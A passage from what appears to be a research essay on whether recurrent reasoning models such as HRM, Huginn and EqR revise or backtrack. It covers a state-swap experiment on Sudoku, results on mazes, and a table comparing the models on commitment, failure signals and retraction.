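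Another of their experiments is evidence against recomputation. They replaced the high-level state in one Sudoku with the state from a different puzzle at segment 4 (counting from 0). Accuracy fell by 60.6 points, although the model had 11 more segments in which to read the original puzzle and recover. The output moved towards the other puzzle's solution and overwrote some of the given clues. HRM therefore relies heavily on the grid it already holds. Mazes offer less to study because the share of decoded grids with a valid path rises from 24.7 to 88.7 per cent after one more segment, then levels off near 93 per cent.

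Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as gradually refining a solution, while Ren and Liu describe it as guessing. Part of the disagreement comes from averaging, as in the neuroscientists' dispute over steps and ramps. Ren and Liu also found that some failed puzzles settled on a wrong grid and others wandered, while Rodrigues and Kang report that the failed runs in their sample of 200 stayed scattered and kept oscillating. In those runs, a digit that disappears may simply return with the next oscillation.

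| Condition | Huginn's answer reversals | HRM on Sudoku | HRM on mazes | EqR's alternating predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Partial: one answer leads for three loops, with no minimum margin | Good: the state stays near a wrong grid and strongly affects later output | Weak: several paths seem to be present at once | Weak: the model returns to each answer in turn |
| Failure signal | None identified | Violations are readable, but no evidence that the model uses them | None identified | None identified |
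| Retraction | The first answer loses its lead; it has no earlier part to keep | Wrong digits disappear; no count of which digits survive | Blocked paths disappear in pictures | Temporary: the old prediction comes back |
| New continuation | No: every option is in the question | Unclear: the solution appears within one or two segments | Doubtful: the final path may be among the early ones | No: the model repeats earlier predictions |
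| Dependence | No test | One indirect test, with a negative result | No test of a failure signal | No test |
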